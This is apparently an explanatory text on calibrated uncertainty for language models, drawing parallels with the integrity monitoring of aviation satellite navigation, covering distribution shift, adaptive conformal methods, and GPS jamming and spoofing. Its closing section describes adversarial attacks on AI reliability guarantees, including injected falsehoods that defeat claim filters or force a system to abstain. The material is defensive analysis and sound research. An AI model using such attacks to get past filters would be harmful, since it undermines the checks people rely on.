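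The guarantee for a particular calibration set can weaken even more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare kind of case has a weight of 21 and all others have a weight close to 1. Bounds that scale with the largest weight effectively shrink the calibration set by a factor of 21, although the rule of thumb estimates a loss of less than a quarter.

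For language models, the weights are hard to estimate. The usual method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converts its probabilities into weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that prompts vary in too many ways for this to work reliably. If the new prompts look very different from the old ones, a single new prompt can outweigh the whole calibration set, and the prediction set then has to include every possible answer.

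Lin and colleagues estimate the weights from each prompt's embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. They also replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that the new prompt cannot dominate. The method needs a batch of new prompts but not their correct answers. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, it gave more reliable coverage than ordinary conformal prediction, especially when the subjects differed greatly. The method still depends on how well the embeddings represent the differences that affect the model's errors.

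### Adjusting after each error

Gibbs and Candès developed a method that requires no knowledge of how the data have changed. It widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target failure rate, αₜ is the rate used to calculate the current interval, and errₜ is 1 if that interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how quickly the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss.

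Over T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by no more than:

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any data. With the values above and α₁ = 0.1, the limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000. Reducing it to 10⁻⁷ with the same step size would take about two billion predictions.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily swings in share prices. The coverage of a fixed conformal method fell well below 90% for long periods with some companies, including the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year periods varied no more than chance would explain.

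The true size of a price swing is known the next day, but a language model's operator may never learn whether an answer was correct. The method also adapts only after it has missed. If every new error suddenly exceeded all the past ones, the method would miss 23 times in a row before its interval became infinite. That might be acceptable for daily forecasts, but not for aircraft approaches.

Later versions adapt faster or give stronger guarantees over short periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes three assumptions from an earlier short-term result, including that the size of the change is known and that nobody refits the model. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises past predictions to adapt faster, but its coverage guarantee still applies to the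 long run.

### How WAAS prepares for a storm

The ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, delays satellite signals. At middle latitudes, a simple model usually describes the delay well. But during disturbances, the vertical delay there can differ by more than 3 metres between places 10 km apart, or change by 4 metres in a minute. Aircraft may use a correction from WAAS for up to 10 minutes. If the delay kept changing by 4 metres a minute, a single measurement could be 40 metres out by the end of that time.

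WAAS therefore broadcasts error estimates that allow for changes during the life of a correction and for disturbances the ground stations might have missed. A station observes the ionosphere only along the paths of the signals it receives, so Walter and colleagues say that the estimates must cover the worst disturbance that could be present given where those paths lie. When conditions become too severe, WAAS withdraws the service, as it did in January 2026. Future ARAIM receivers will avoid much of the problem by comparing two frequencies, which the ionosphere delays by different amounts.

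WAAS monitors the cause of the errors, so unlike the adaptive conformal method, it can react before anyone receives a dangerous position. An AI operator could similarly look for unusual prompts and make the system abstain more often when they appear. But the questions people ask can change overnight, whereas decades of measurements show how quickly the ionosphere can change. The model may also get ordinary-looking prompts wrong.

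### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, while spoofing imitates them to produce a false position. Jamming mainly affects continuity and availability, because a receiver that loses the signals cannot compute a position and the crew can see that it has failed. Spoofing threatens integrity, because false signals that are consistent with one another act like faults of the form f = Gd. No consistency check can detect these faults, and the protection level can look normal.

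The protection level equation has no term for deliberate interference. Its fault priors describe accidental failures in clocks, orbits and ground systems. Interference is also not random, and the risk is far higher near a transmitter. Under WAAS's averaging rule, safe approaches elsewhere could not offset that higher risk.

Interference has grown quickly. Flight data from the airline association IATA showed that events in which aircraft lost GPS signals increased by 220% between 2021 and 2024. In June 2025, IATA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a joint plan that calls for standard ways to report interference, tighter controls on jamming devices, better coordination with the military, and a minimum network of traditional radio beacons as a backup.

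The beacons and inertial sensors are useful because they work independently of satellites. Inertial sensors track an aircraft's motion from its accelerations and rotations. Their errors grow with time, so they provide a better check over minutes than over hours. Receivers can also check that signals arrive from different directions, as they would from real satellites spread across the sky, or use cryptography to verify that the navigation data are genuine. However, a signal carrying genuine data can still be delayed, which makes the distance measurement wrong because it depends on arrival time.

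### Hostile inputs to AI systems

An attacker can undermine a conformal guarantee by choosing the cases the system sees. If a system gives a confident wrong answer to one question in 1,000, someone who finds such a question can ask it every time. The measured error rate of 0.1% may still be right for ordinary questions, but it does not limit the attack's success rate.

A developer can account for attacks that change an input only slightly by raising the cut-off. Suppose the correct answer's score is at most 0.80 in 90% of ordinary cases, and no permitted change can raise it by more than 0.10. Raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 then gives at least 90% coverage under attack, because every correct answer that was within the old cut-off is still within the new one. The higher cut-off also makes the prediction sets larger. This method can work for images if the attacker can alter each pixel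 only by a limited amount. It is much harder for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

ARAIM tolerates errors of any size, provided that they affect only the combinations of satellites on its list. Spoofing can violate this condition by replacing all the signals together. Similarly, a guarantee that assumes only small changes to a document does not cover an attacker who rewrites all of it.

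Chen and colleagues tested claim filters by replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in models' answers with false ones that another language model had written to resemble natural mistakes. The share of answers with no false claim after filtering fell sharply, to well below the target. The false claims were not designed to defeat the particular filter, so an attacker who targeted it might lower that share further.

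They then added similar falsehoods to the calibration set. The filter still missed its target when the calibration set contained too few of them. It met the target when the proportions matched, but it left far more answers empty because its scores could not separate the false claims from the true ones. An attacker who cannot get a falsehood past such a filter may still stop the system from answering, much as jamming prevents a receiver from calculating its position.
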